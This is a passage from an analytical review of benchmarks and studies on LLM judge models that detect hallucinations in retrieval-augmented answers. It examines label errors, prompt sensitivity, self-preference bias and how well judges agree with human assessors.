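The original annotators missed some indisputable errors. One article reported an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, and a model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source named a plaintiff as Joe Doe, and a model changed this to the more familiar John Doe. A judge that caught either error would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

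GPT-4 Turbo's measured precision of 46.9% may therefore be too low. If the annotators missed hallucinations in 40% of the responses counted as its false alarms, the same share as among all responses labelled clean, its precision would have been about 68%. The share could be higher, since a competent judge should flag flawed answers more often than sound ones. This is only a rough estimate, because Yu and colleagues did not rescore GPT-4 Turbo.

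### Omissions or a stricter standard

The new labels cannot simply be taken as correct, because a model chose which cases people reviewed again, and the reviewers knew that a model had disagreed with the annotators in every case. Yu and colleagues also give 1,546 as both the number of cases the model flagged and the number in which the new labels differ from the old. Taken literally, this means the reviewers changed every annotation the model disputed, which would be surprising for an independent check, though it may just be loose wording.

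Errors that both the original annotators and the model missed remain uncorrected. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the 1,129 cases without a disagreement and found more than 98% of the 70 correct, so at most one was wrong. One error in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 8%, or close to 90 undetected errors across the 1,129 cases.

The kinds of error that the reviewers added give some idea of how much depends on strictness:

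| Newly marked spans | Share |
|---|---|
| Generalisation beyond the source | 38.6% |
| Wrong number or faulty logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

Generalisations and inferences, which make up 56% of the new spans, leave more room for judgement than wrong numbers, which are errors under any standard. In one example, the source describes Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and a model calls it "a common route" for people joining a terrorist group. A strict reader would mark this because an easy route isn't necessarily a common one, while a lenient reader might accept it as a fair paraphrase. RAGTruth's definition of subtle baseless information seems to support the strict reading, so the original annotators may have missed many of these spans even under the original rules. But people can apply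 the same rule more or less strictly, and no one has had new annotators relabel the set without a model's involvement to see how much of the increase would remain.

The stricter labels also raise the F1 a detector can get by flagging every response. If about 62% of the responses in RAGTruth-Enhance contain a hallucination, that F1 is about 0.77. Yu and colleagues compared RT4CHART with four other detectors, all of which scored lower than that. The best of the four, a commercial product from Vectara, scored 0.724. RT4CHART scored 0.845 with GPT-4o mini as its judge model. With the stronger GLM-4.7, it scored 0.795, with a recall of 0.992 and a precision of 0.663, so it flagged roughly nine out of ten responses.

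*LEMON* (2026) provides separate evidence that judge models do over-flag. It adds responses from three newer models to RAGTruth and has Qwen2.5 32B label them. In a sample of these labels, most flagged spans were genuine hallucinations, but false alarms were the most common error and clear misses were rare. Combining the two sets of labels would make the newer models look worse than the older ones even if they hallucinated equally often, because the original annotators marked too little and Qwen marks too much.

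The omissions also affect judges that learn from human examples. Vectara's FaithJudge, introduced in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), relies on human-annotated hallucinations, so it may also fail to flag what the annotators left unmarked.

### One label for a whole text

RAGTruth's annotators had to mark specific words, and a single marked span makes the whole response count as hallucinated. Many other datasets have just one human label for each text. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes the text unfaithful in those datasets too, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a text when most of it is right.

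The study had no human labels for individual sentences, so it used five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether the source supported each sentence of a summary. Each summary then got two scores from these verdicts. The minimum is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise, and the mean is the share that pass. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum, at least when the models' verdicts are accurate.

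The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five models on the other two. With Qwen3 32B, for instance, the correlation was 0.24 for the mean and 0.19 for the minimum on a dataset that includes 224 items from RAGTruth.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Like Yu and colleagues' strict rule, the minimum is very sensitive to mistaken rejections. Zhang and colleagues calculated the highest error rate at which their argument would still hold, and estimated the models' error rates from sentences they had labelled themselves. They report that these rates stay below the limit even when the margin of uncertainty is included. In their table, however, the upper end of the uncertainty range exceeds the limit for all five models on one dataset and for three of the five on another.

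HaluEval, one of the two datasets with a uniform result, treats existing reference summaries as faithful and pairs them with false versions written by ChatGPT. No annotator judged these summaries, yet the mean still fitted the labels better than the minimum, so the pattern can arise without lenient annotators. One likely cause is that the reference summaries, which come from news sites, contain leftovers such as links to other articles.

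The manual check is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took summaries labelled faithful in which each of the five models had rejected at least one sentence, and reviewed the sentences that all five had rejected. Across the four datasets, they judged 61 of 78 unfaithful. Some were only leftover web text, but others were factual errors. In one RAGTruth item, a model's answer included the claim that a Skype username can be used to find someone's IP address. The passages explained how to find the username but didn't connect it with an IP address.

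Labelling sentence by sentence doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also split more than 10,000 sentences with human labels into small claims, about five per sentence. The labels again correlated better with the mean than with the minimum, this time in all ten comparisons. They then read 20 sentences that annotators had approved but in which all five models had rejected a claim. They confirmed an error in nine. One of the nine cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386.

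### TRIVIA+ and the accuracy of single annotators

The TRIVIA+ dataset, which Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has more labels per answer than RAGTruth and much longer documents. Its documents average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for those that accompany RAGTruth's questions. It contains 3,224 answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model that the researchers couldn't name for legal reasons. The questions come from five existing collections, including TriviaQA and CovidQA.

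Chen and colleagues kept only questions for which the commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, so that they could get enough hallucinations without paying people to read thousands of good answers. People found hallucinations in 35% of the final set of answers, but this rate reflects the selection as well as the models. The rate was 18% for the commercial model and just over 40% for each of the others.

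The labelling rules resemble RAGTruth's. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the correct dates and adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. The document doesn't give a casualty figure, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. Conversely, annotators had to accept a statement they knew to be wrong if the document supported it.

Eighteen people fluent in English did the labelling. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that figure would be about 92% if each were right 77% of the time and their mistakes were independent, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are another reason not to treat RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement as a measure of accuracy.

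Chen and colleagues responded by collecting more votes. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more joined if there was no clear majority. They then dropped the weakest annotators, using a statistical model that estimates each person's error rate from disagreements, and had three people label the rest of the data. Where three people had voted, kappa was 0.46, using a version of the statistic for more than two graders. Chen and colleagues call this fair to good, but it is well below the 0.67 that the Stanford textbook sets as a minimum. The labels are therefore an uncertain standard, even though they took far more effort per answer than most.

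### Hallucinations written to order

Researchers can avoid the cost of annotation by asking a model to produce hallucinations. HaluEval also has a question-answering part, for which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote wrong answers. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on these answers and on naturally occurring hallucinations. Each cell below gives F1, with AUC, the ranking score from the ReDeEP test, in brackets.

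| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B trained on each dataset | 0.996 (0.999) | 0.671 (0.871) | 0.663 (0.777) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 (0.815) | 0.617 (0.825) | 0.694 (0.766) |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 (0.906) | 0.346 (0.586) | 0.675 (0.795) |

The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, but no detector reached an F1 of 0.7 on natural hallucinations. The scores for the trained detector and SelfCheckGPT are somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on the test data.

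In a plot of numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's false answers formed groups apart from the correct ones, whereas natural hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers. The trained detector may therefore have learned what GPT-3.5 Turbo's made-up answers look like, which would not help it find another model's natural hallucinations. The labels for such data may also be wrong, because a model asked for a false answer may fail to produce one, and an answer labeled correct may contain an error that nobody looked for.

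The judge's performance differed less between HaluEval and RAGTruth than its F1 scores suggest. Half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, but only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test are. When hallucinations are rarer, the same rate of false alarms on good answers lowers precision, and therefore F1. AUC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, and the judge's AUC was slightly higher on RAGTruth, so the judge distinguished hallucinated answers from good ones about equally well in both datasets. The trained detector and SelfCheckGPT did get worse on RAGTruth.

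Chen and colleagues also conclude that a judge with a newer model and a carefully written prompt can now compete with trained detectors. This revises what the first RAGTruth results suggested. On TRIVIA+, the judge had a slightly higher F1 than the trained Mistral but a slightly lower AUC.

### Longer documents

All the detectors had lower F1 scores on TRIVIA+ when the document was long:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
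|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

Chen and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline for every detector, but here too the share of hallucinations matters, since it was 40% for short documents and 28% for long ones. A judge that caught hallucinations and raised false alarms at the same rates regardless of length would drop from an F1 of about 0.73 to about 0.64 for this reason alone. Claude's F1 fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.71 to 0.62, so these figures don't establish that it had more trouble with long documents.

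The other two detectors lost more than 0.2, which is too much to explain this way. The trained model may have lost so much partly because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of examples out of its training. ReDeEP, which reads a model's internal activity, could not process between 14% and 22% of the answers on a single graphics processor with 95 gigabytes of memory because the accompanying documents were too long.

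The annotators have to read long documents too. If they miss more errors when the documents are long, those missed errors would account for part of the lower hallucination rate. Judges that correctly flag them would also be marked as raising false alarms, and this would happen more often on the documents people find hardest to check.

### Labels made by a model

Chen and colleagues also produced a set of labels for TRIVIA+ with a commercial model and no human annotators, to imitate what many research teams do. These labels matched the human ones in only 74.9% of cases. They then scored the same detectors against both sets:

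| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, model's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| Claude judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 72.7% | 68.5% |

With three worked examples in its prompt, the Claude judge had an F1 of 0.929 against the model's labels and 0.692 against human labels. The model's labels appear to be the same judge's verdicts without the examples, since they come from the same prompt and their accuracy is identical to that judge's. If so, the 0.929 mostly measures how often Claude's verdicts with the examples match its verdicts without them.

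The detectors least like the judge gained only a little in F1, and their accuracy fell. The model labelled about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, whereas people had labelled 35%, and a larger share of hallucinations tends to raise F1. Model-made labels can change the ranking of detectors as well as inflate their scores. SelfCheckGPT had the highest accuracy of these four against human labels, but it was far behind both versions of the judge against the model's labels.

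A similar concern applies to RAGTruth-Enhance, although people made the final decisions. A model picked the cases for review, so the labels are likely to be most complete for the kinds of error that models detect, and a detector built on a similar model could have an advantage. Yu and colleagues don't identify the model that picked the cases, so it's hard to judge how large this advantage might be for RT4CHART.

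Training on a model's labels did less harm than testing on them. The Mistral detector's F1 against human labels fell from 0.663 to 0.643 when it was trained on the model's labels instead of human ones. Replacing 15% of the human training labels with wrong ones lowered it by a similar amount, to between 0.631 and 0.638. A team with little money for annotation would therefore do better to spend it on labeling test answers than training answers.

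## Why judge models misjudge support

Incomplete labels account for some of the disagreement between judge models and annotators, but judges also make mistakes. A judge may rely on knowledge it should ignore, overlook evidence in a long text, or be stricter or more lenient than people about what counts as a fair inference. Its verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt, and it may favour text that resembles its own output. Newer models do better on some of these problems but not on others.

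### Knowledge the judge should ignore

A judge model has learned many of the same facts as the model it grades. If an answer adds a true detail that the retrieved passages lack, the judge may recognise the detail and mark it as supported. If the passages contradict common knowledge, the judge may reject an answer that reports them accurately.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judge models could set their own knowledge aside. Each judge had to decide whether a candidate answer to a question matched a reference answer. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false one. For a question about goalkeepers, they changed Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows the new reference should accept an answer that names the replacement and reject one that names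 Buffon.

These are some of the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates match the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama scored lower, so it must also have accepted the original answer in at least 28% of the cases where the reference contradicted it. Accepting those answers is the same kind of mistake as marking a true statement as supported when the documents don't support it.

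The judges could follow the task, since their accuracy hardly changed when the false reference matched the answer they would have given on their own. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation that persists in strong models, but in their results GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, which suggests otherwise. The random replacements were also often absurd, and GPT-4o lost only 22 points on SciQ when the replacements were plausible. A judge of support also reads whole passages, which may be harder to disregard than a one-line reference.

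Judges also tend to prefer an answer to a justified refusal. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs. For each pair, the judge sees the context and must choose the better response. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

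OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score, at 55.3%. When the context contained the answer and one response wrongly declined to give it, o1 chose correctly in 96.0% of pairs. When the context didn't contain the answer and declining was right, its score fell to 48.4%.

Memory can't fully explain this result, because the responses competing with the correct refusals were deliberately false. Xu and colleagues suspect that judges favour responses with concrete content. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reran the benchmark and found the same preference in many models. Most of the open-weight judges and reward models (models trained to score responses) did only slightly better than chance overall. Further training on examples of good and bad choices improved them.

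### Long and scattered evidence

To confirm a claim, a judge has to find the relevant sentences and combine them, but to reject one as unsupported, it has to establish that nothing in the whole text supports it. A judge that misses a supporting sentence wrongly flags the claim as unsupported, as with the claim about extending a free trial, and one that misses a contradiction may pass a bad answer.

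It is hard to measure this effect cleanly. On TRIVIA+, judges had lower F1 scores for long documents, but a lower share of hallucinations could explain most of Claude's decline. ContextualJudgeBench has a similar problem. In its tests of support, contexts for question answering average 414 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and contexts for summaries average 1,754. The responses are about equally long. Accuracy was much lower for summaries:

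| Judge | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% |

However, some of the unsupported answers came from a model instructed to write them, whereas the errors in the summaries came from existing human annotations. The results on HaluEval suggest that errors written on instruction can be easier to spot, so context length may account for only part of the gap.

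Judges seem to have more trouble with long responses than with long contexts. Depending on context length, six strong judges averaged between 43% and 64% accuracy on the shortest responses, and between 12% and 58% on those over 256 tokens. But many of the longest responses come from pairs that test conciseness, where judges often chose the wordier response. On the question-answering pairs that test conciseness, o1 scored 15.3%.

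A judge could search the context as it works instead of reading everything once. Zhao, Hu and colleagues, in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, report that a judge that searches over several turns does better than single-turn judges. Their benchmark covers medical, legal and academic-review texts and tests how well judges assess another model's reasoning, a broader task than checking support.

### Borderline inferences and FaithBench

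Even a judge that finds all the evidence has to decide how far an answer may go beyond it. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, built a set of summaries with labels that take account of borderline cases. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked each suspect phrase as one of three types:

- Unwanted: the passage contradicts the statement, or the statement is neither supported nor true.
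- Benign: the passage doesn't support the statement, but general knowledge or logic does, and a reader would probably accept it.
- Questionable: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

The annotators often disagreed at first, then discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but allows more than two graders. Alpha was 0.748 for distinguishing unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, but only 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category and benign ones counted as consistent. A judge can't closely match human labels when the annotators disagree about them.

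In the original FaithBench test, the best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a judge flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes.

The way Bao and colleagues selected the summaries explains much of this. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, on summaries by ten models from Vectara's public hallucination leaderboard. They favoured source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, because obvious hallucinations, which detectors already catch, seemed a poor use of annotators' time.

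When detectors disagree, their average accuracy is limited. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at most three are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 60%. If each detector were right 80% of the time overall and their errors were independent, their average accuracy on these summaries would be only 56%.

This limit applies directly only to the detectors used to select the summaries. GPT-4 Turbo wasn't one of them, but summaries on which five detectors disagree are probably hard for other detectors too. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for such challenging cases, so the often-quoted FaithBench figure of about 50% is not an estimate of how often judges are right about ordinary answers.

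How a test treats borderline cases also affects a judge's score. The original test counted summaries labelled "questionable" as hallucinated and those labelled "benign" as consistent, and GPT-4o scored 56.3%. A later test in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* left out both types, and GPT-4o scored 62.5% with essentially the same prompt. The later test also had more articles and combined the annotators' labels differently, which may account for some of the improvement.

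### FaithJudge and labelled examples

FaithJudge gives the judge examples of how people graded other answers to the same source:

1. People mark the hallucinations in several models' answers based on one source text.
2. The judge's prompt includes the source and these answers, together with the marked phrases and their labels.
3. The judge reads a new answer based on the same source and decides whether it contains a hallucination.

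To test the method on FaithBench, Vectara's researchers and their colleagues showed the judge nine annotated summaries of an article and had it grade the tenth. The examples raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini-high from 68.8%, the best score without examples, to 84.0%. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve. On RAGTruth's questions, which are less adversarial, o3-mini-high rose from 81.6% to 85.4%.

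As the number of examples grew, the judge flagged more of the summaries with hallucinations and only slightly more of the good ones. Different models probably make similar mistakes with the same article, so the marked phrases direct the judge to the difficult parts.

The method's main limit is that it needs human-labelled answers for every source. This is practical for a leaderboard that gives each new model the same articles, but a company whose retriever returns different passages for each customer's question would have no labelled answers to give the judge. The test may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the graded summaries came from the same ten models as the examples, and a newer model might make different mistakes.

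Even with examples, o3-mini-high was lenient towards benign hallucinations:

| Human label | Summaries | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 203 | 176 (87%) |
| Benign | 84 | 50 (60%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 29 (43%) |
| Unwanted | 396 | 74 (19%) |

The 84.0% leaves out the benign and questionable summaries. Under RAGTruth's rule, every benign summary would count as hallucinated, so the 50 that passed would be misses. The judge may have accepted the added details as true or as fair inferences. The counts can't separate these causes, because the benign label covers both general knowledge and logical reasoning.

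### Two judges, the same answers

Recent judges also disagree with each other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, October 2026) compared two judge models on 220 retrieval-augmented answers. Ragas first scored the answers for faithfulness using GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored them again without seeing the Ragas results. With a pass threshold of 0.5, the two agreed on 172 answers (78.2%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.353.

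The figures differ so much because both judges passed most of the answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Putting the two figures into the formula for kappa gives a chance agreement of about 66%:

(0.782 − 0.663) ÷ (1 − 0.663) ≈ 0.353

If both judges passed the same share of answers, that share was about 79%, and each failed about 47 answers. Both would have failed only about 23 of the same answers, so when one judge failed an answer, the other would have failed it only about half the time. A developer using a judge to find bad answers would get quite different lists from the two.

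Ragas and Opus gave similar scores on average, 0.727 and 0.697. But their scores for individual answers differed by 0.245 on average, and only about half were within 0.1 of each other. Ragas gave the top score to 126 answers and Opus gave it to 113. Levy and colleagues attribute this to Opus being stricter about partly supported answers.

However, the comparison changed both the judge model and the scoring method. Opus gave each whole answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, while Ragas calculates the share of supported claims. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference in scoring.

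*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes how each judge applies its own threshold for what counts as support when checking citations. Averaging their verdicts doesn't solve this, because the average of several arbitrary thresholds is still arbitrary. Researchers need human labels to set the threshold.

### The wording of the prompt

Some prompts explicitly set the threshold for support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote guidelines, the judge may use only the quoted text as evidence. If it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The faithfulness prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) lets a model add unverifiable statements from its own knowledge unless the task requires it to rely on the context. A true detail missing from the passages should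 fail under the clinical prompt but might pass under the other, even if both judges follow their instructions.

Prompts for nearly the same task can also give different results. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares three prompts on RAGTruth's news summaries. One comes from Ragas and checks a list of claims. The others grade the whole summary, and come from the FACTS Grounding leaderboard and from a 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues. The table gives balanced accuracy:

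| Judge | Ragas | FACTS | Luo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| o3-mini-high | 74.6% | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.3% | 74.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B was the best of these judges with the Ragas prompt, but GPT-4o was the best with the Luo prompt. No prompt was best in every case. On FaithBench, o3-mini-high scored lowest with the Luo prompt (63.3%) and highest with the FACTS prompt (68.8%). A claim about how well a model judges therefore applies only to the prompt it was tested with.

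Much newer judges are still sensitive to what the prompt contains. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied answers that cite internet standards. Newer standards sometimes replace older ones, so a citation can be out of date. The judge received the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some runs, it also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so for 24 outdated citations the line wrongly listed the old document as still in force.

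| Judge | Faults caught without the line | Faults caught with the wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges also caught fewer faults when the line said only that the record listed no replacement, which was true. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude regained most of the detections they had lost, although the change for Claude wasn't statistically significant. Gemma regained few. The judges that recovered also went back to raising false alarms about documents that a newer one had only updated.

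A judge can reasonably trust an official record over its own reading of two abstracts, so the record is partly to blame. The test is also about whether a document is current, not whether it supports a claim. But developers often give judges extra information, such as a document's status or source, and these results suggest that a mistake in that information can override evidence the judge would otherwise have used correctly.

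### Repeating and combining verdicts

A developer can measure a judge's consistency without human labels by changing something that shouldn't matter and running the judge again. ContextualJudgeBench reverses the order of the two responses and checks whether the judge chooses the same one. Six strong judges, including o1 and GPT-4o, did so on average for between 50% of pairs, the rate expected from random choice, and 88%, depending on the lengths of the context and responses.

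The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) runs the same prompt five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and takes a vote. This reduces errors that depend on the order, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, so consistent verdicts aren't evidence of accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step and combined several of its verdicts, it lost 65.4 points on SciQ, compared with 66.2 without voting.

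Using several different judges doesn't reliably help either. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a panel of three rarely did better than its strongest member. With FaithJudge, a vote among four models scored 80.2% on FaithBench, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini-high alone. On RAGTruth's summaries, a different panel, of three models, scored 88.0%, compared with 84.9% for o3-mini-high. A weaker judge can improve a panel if it makes different mistakes, but if it is much weaker, its vote may overturn a correct verdict.

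### Text like the judge's own

Researchers have often found that judge models prefer their own writing, a bias called self-preference. It is easy to confuse with accurate grading, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate judgments of their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical answers, compares an answer's rank from the model that wrote it with the same answer's average rank from outside judges. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it first, the bias is two places.

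*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a judge's bias toward its own answers grows with answer length on medical and coding tasks, and is stronger when the judge recognises its own text. Those answers don't come from retrieved documents. A judge's preferences might matter less when it checks support, because it can compare the answer with the documents.

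An early retrieval study suggests this, though its models are now old. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B rate passages from 1 to 5. People wrote some of the passages, and the others were the models' rewrites with the same facts. When the prompt asked about general quality, both models rated the rewrites higher. When it asked how well a passage would help answer a question, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no significant preference, but Llama still favored the rewrites. On Natural Questions, Llama rated its own passages 0.56 points above the human ones.

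Much of this was a preference for machine-written text in general. Llama also rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's passages 0.44 points above the human ones, and under the general prompt GPT-3.5 Turbo rated Llama's passages slightly higher than its own. The models in the study rated passages rather than finished answers.

The tests of FaithJudge do cover finished answers and summaries. Three models graded their own responses and each other's, with these numbers of responses flagged as hallucinated out of 511:

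| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge gave its own responses the best result. Llama flagged only 16 more of its own responses than of o3-mini-high's, while the other judges flagged 41 and 43 more of Llama's, so Llama may have judged its own responses a little less strictly. The judges differed much more in strictness, with Llama flagging more than three times as many of o3-mini-high's responses as Gemini did.

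More recently, Levy and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same questions and retrieved documents, and scored both models' answers using Ragas with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Claude's answers had higher average faithfulness in all four retrieval set-ups, by between 0.027 and 0.184, and the difference was statistically significant in two. If GPT-5.1 favours its own answers, the effect was too weak to put them ahead. Such a bias could still have reduced Claude's lead, but there are no human labels for the same answers to check this.

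## How far judge models agree with expert graders

Developers usually defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with people. Many published figures fall between 80% and 90%, and papers often call the human graders experts. Readers need to check what those graders did, because the tasks differed. Some decided whether a source supports a sentence, some compared an answer with a reference answer, and some only picked the answer they liked better. Good agreement on one task is weak evidence of good agreement on another. For example, a judge comparing two short answers doesn't have to find the one relevant sentence in a long passage.

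It also matters who the experts were and what they labeled. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of automatically written research overviews, the expert annotators were 11 doctoral students in computer science, and the judge agreed with them on 66% to 83% of labels, depending on the task. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of faulty citations in answers from search-based models, had panels of ten specialists per field rate the cells of a scoring matrix, but the labels used to validate the judge came from three annotators for each of 200 samples per task. The judge's kappa against their majority label was between 0.79 and 0.88.

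### Assessors and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

At TREC 2024, NIST trained assessors to judge whether cited passages support the sentences citing them. For 22 of the 36 questions, the assessors graded 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its first cited passage without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The table shows each combination of assessor and GPT-4o labels as a share of all pairs. Some cells are calculated from the published totals.

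| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the assessor agreed on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o gave the higher label in about 31% and the lower one in about 13%, so it was the more lenient grader. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o marked a sentence as partly supported and the assessor marked it as unsupported.

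Thakur and colleagues call this high agreement. With these totals, though, two graders would agree on 34% of pairs by chance, which puts kappa at about 0.33. That figure understates the agreement a little because it counts every disagreement as equally bad, and only about 7% of pairs got "full support" from one grader and "no support" from the other.

A developer looking for hallucinations mostly cares whether a sentence is fully supported. On that simpler question, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 74% of pairs. GPT-4o flagged about 73% of the sentences that the assessors judged less than fully supported, and about a quarter of those they judged fully supported. How strict a judge model looks depends partly on how strict the human graders are. GPT-4o flagged fewer sentences overall than the assessors did, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged more than the human graders did on RAGTruth.

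### When people see the model's label first

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72% of 4,165 pairs, and kappa rose to about 0.57 by the same calculation.

People who start from someone else's answer tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. An assessor who sees "partial support" needs a reason to change it, and with a borderline sentence there is seldom one. Approving a label is also less work than choosing one. The disagreements that disappeared fit this explanation. The share of pairs that GPT-4o marked as partly supported and the assessor marked as unsupported fell from 15.1% to about 8.5%. The share with full support from GPT-4o and none from the assessor hardly changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%. Assessors still overruled the model when they thought it was plainly wrong.

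A more favorable explanation is that the label prompted assessors to find a supporting sentence they had overlooked. But if that happened often, cases where GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none should have become rarer. The comparison is also imperfect because the assessors worked on different questions in the two conditions, and one set may have been easier.

The 72% measures how often assessors left a label unchanged, so it shouldn't be treated as independent agreement. A similar problem affects *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), a paper on automating biomedical research. Three domain experts reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts on research protocols together with its reasons. They found 71% to 91% of the verdicts correct, depending on the criterion, averaging 80%. Agreement among the experts reached a kappa as high as 0.95, but some of that may come from all three having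 read the same explanation first.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements at random from each question, 537 pairs in all, and had another person label them from scratch.

| Reviewer's label matched | Assessors had graded from scratch | Assessors had seen GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

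Kappa in the first condition was 0.29 between the reviewer and GPT-4o, and −0.03 between the reviewer and the assessors. These low values can't be compared with ordinary kappas. The sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor differ, so whenever the reviewer agrees with one, they disagree with the other.

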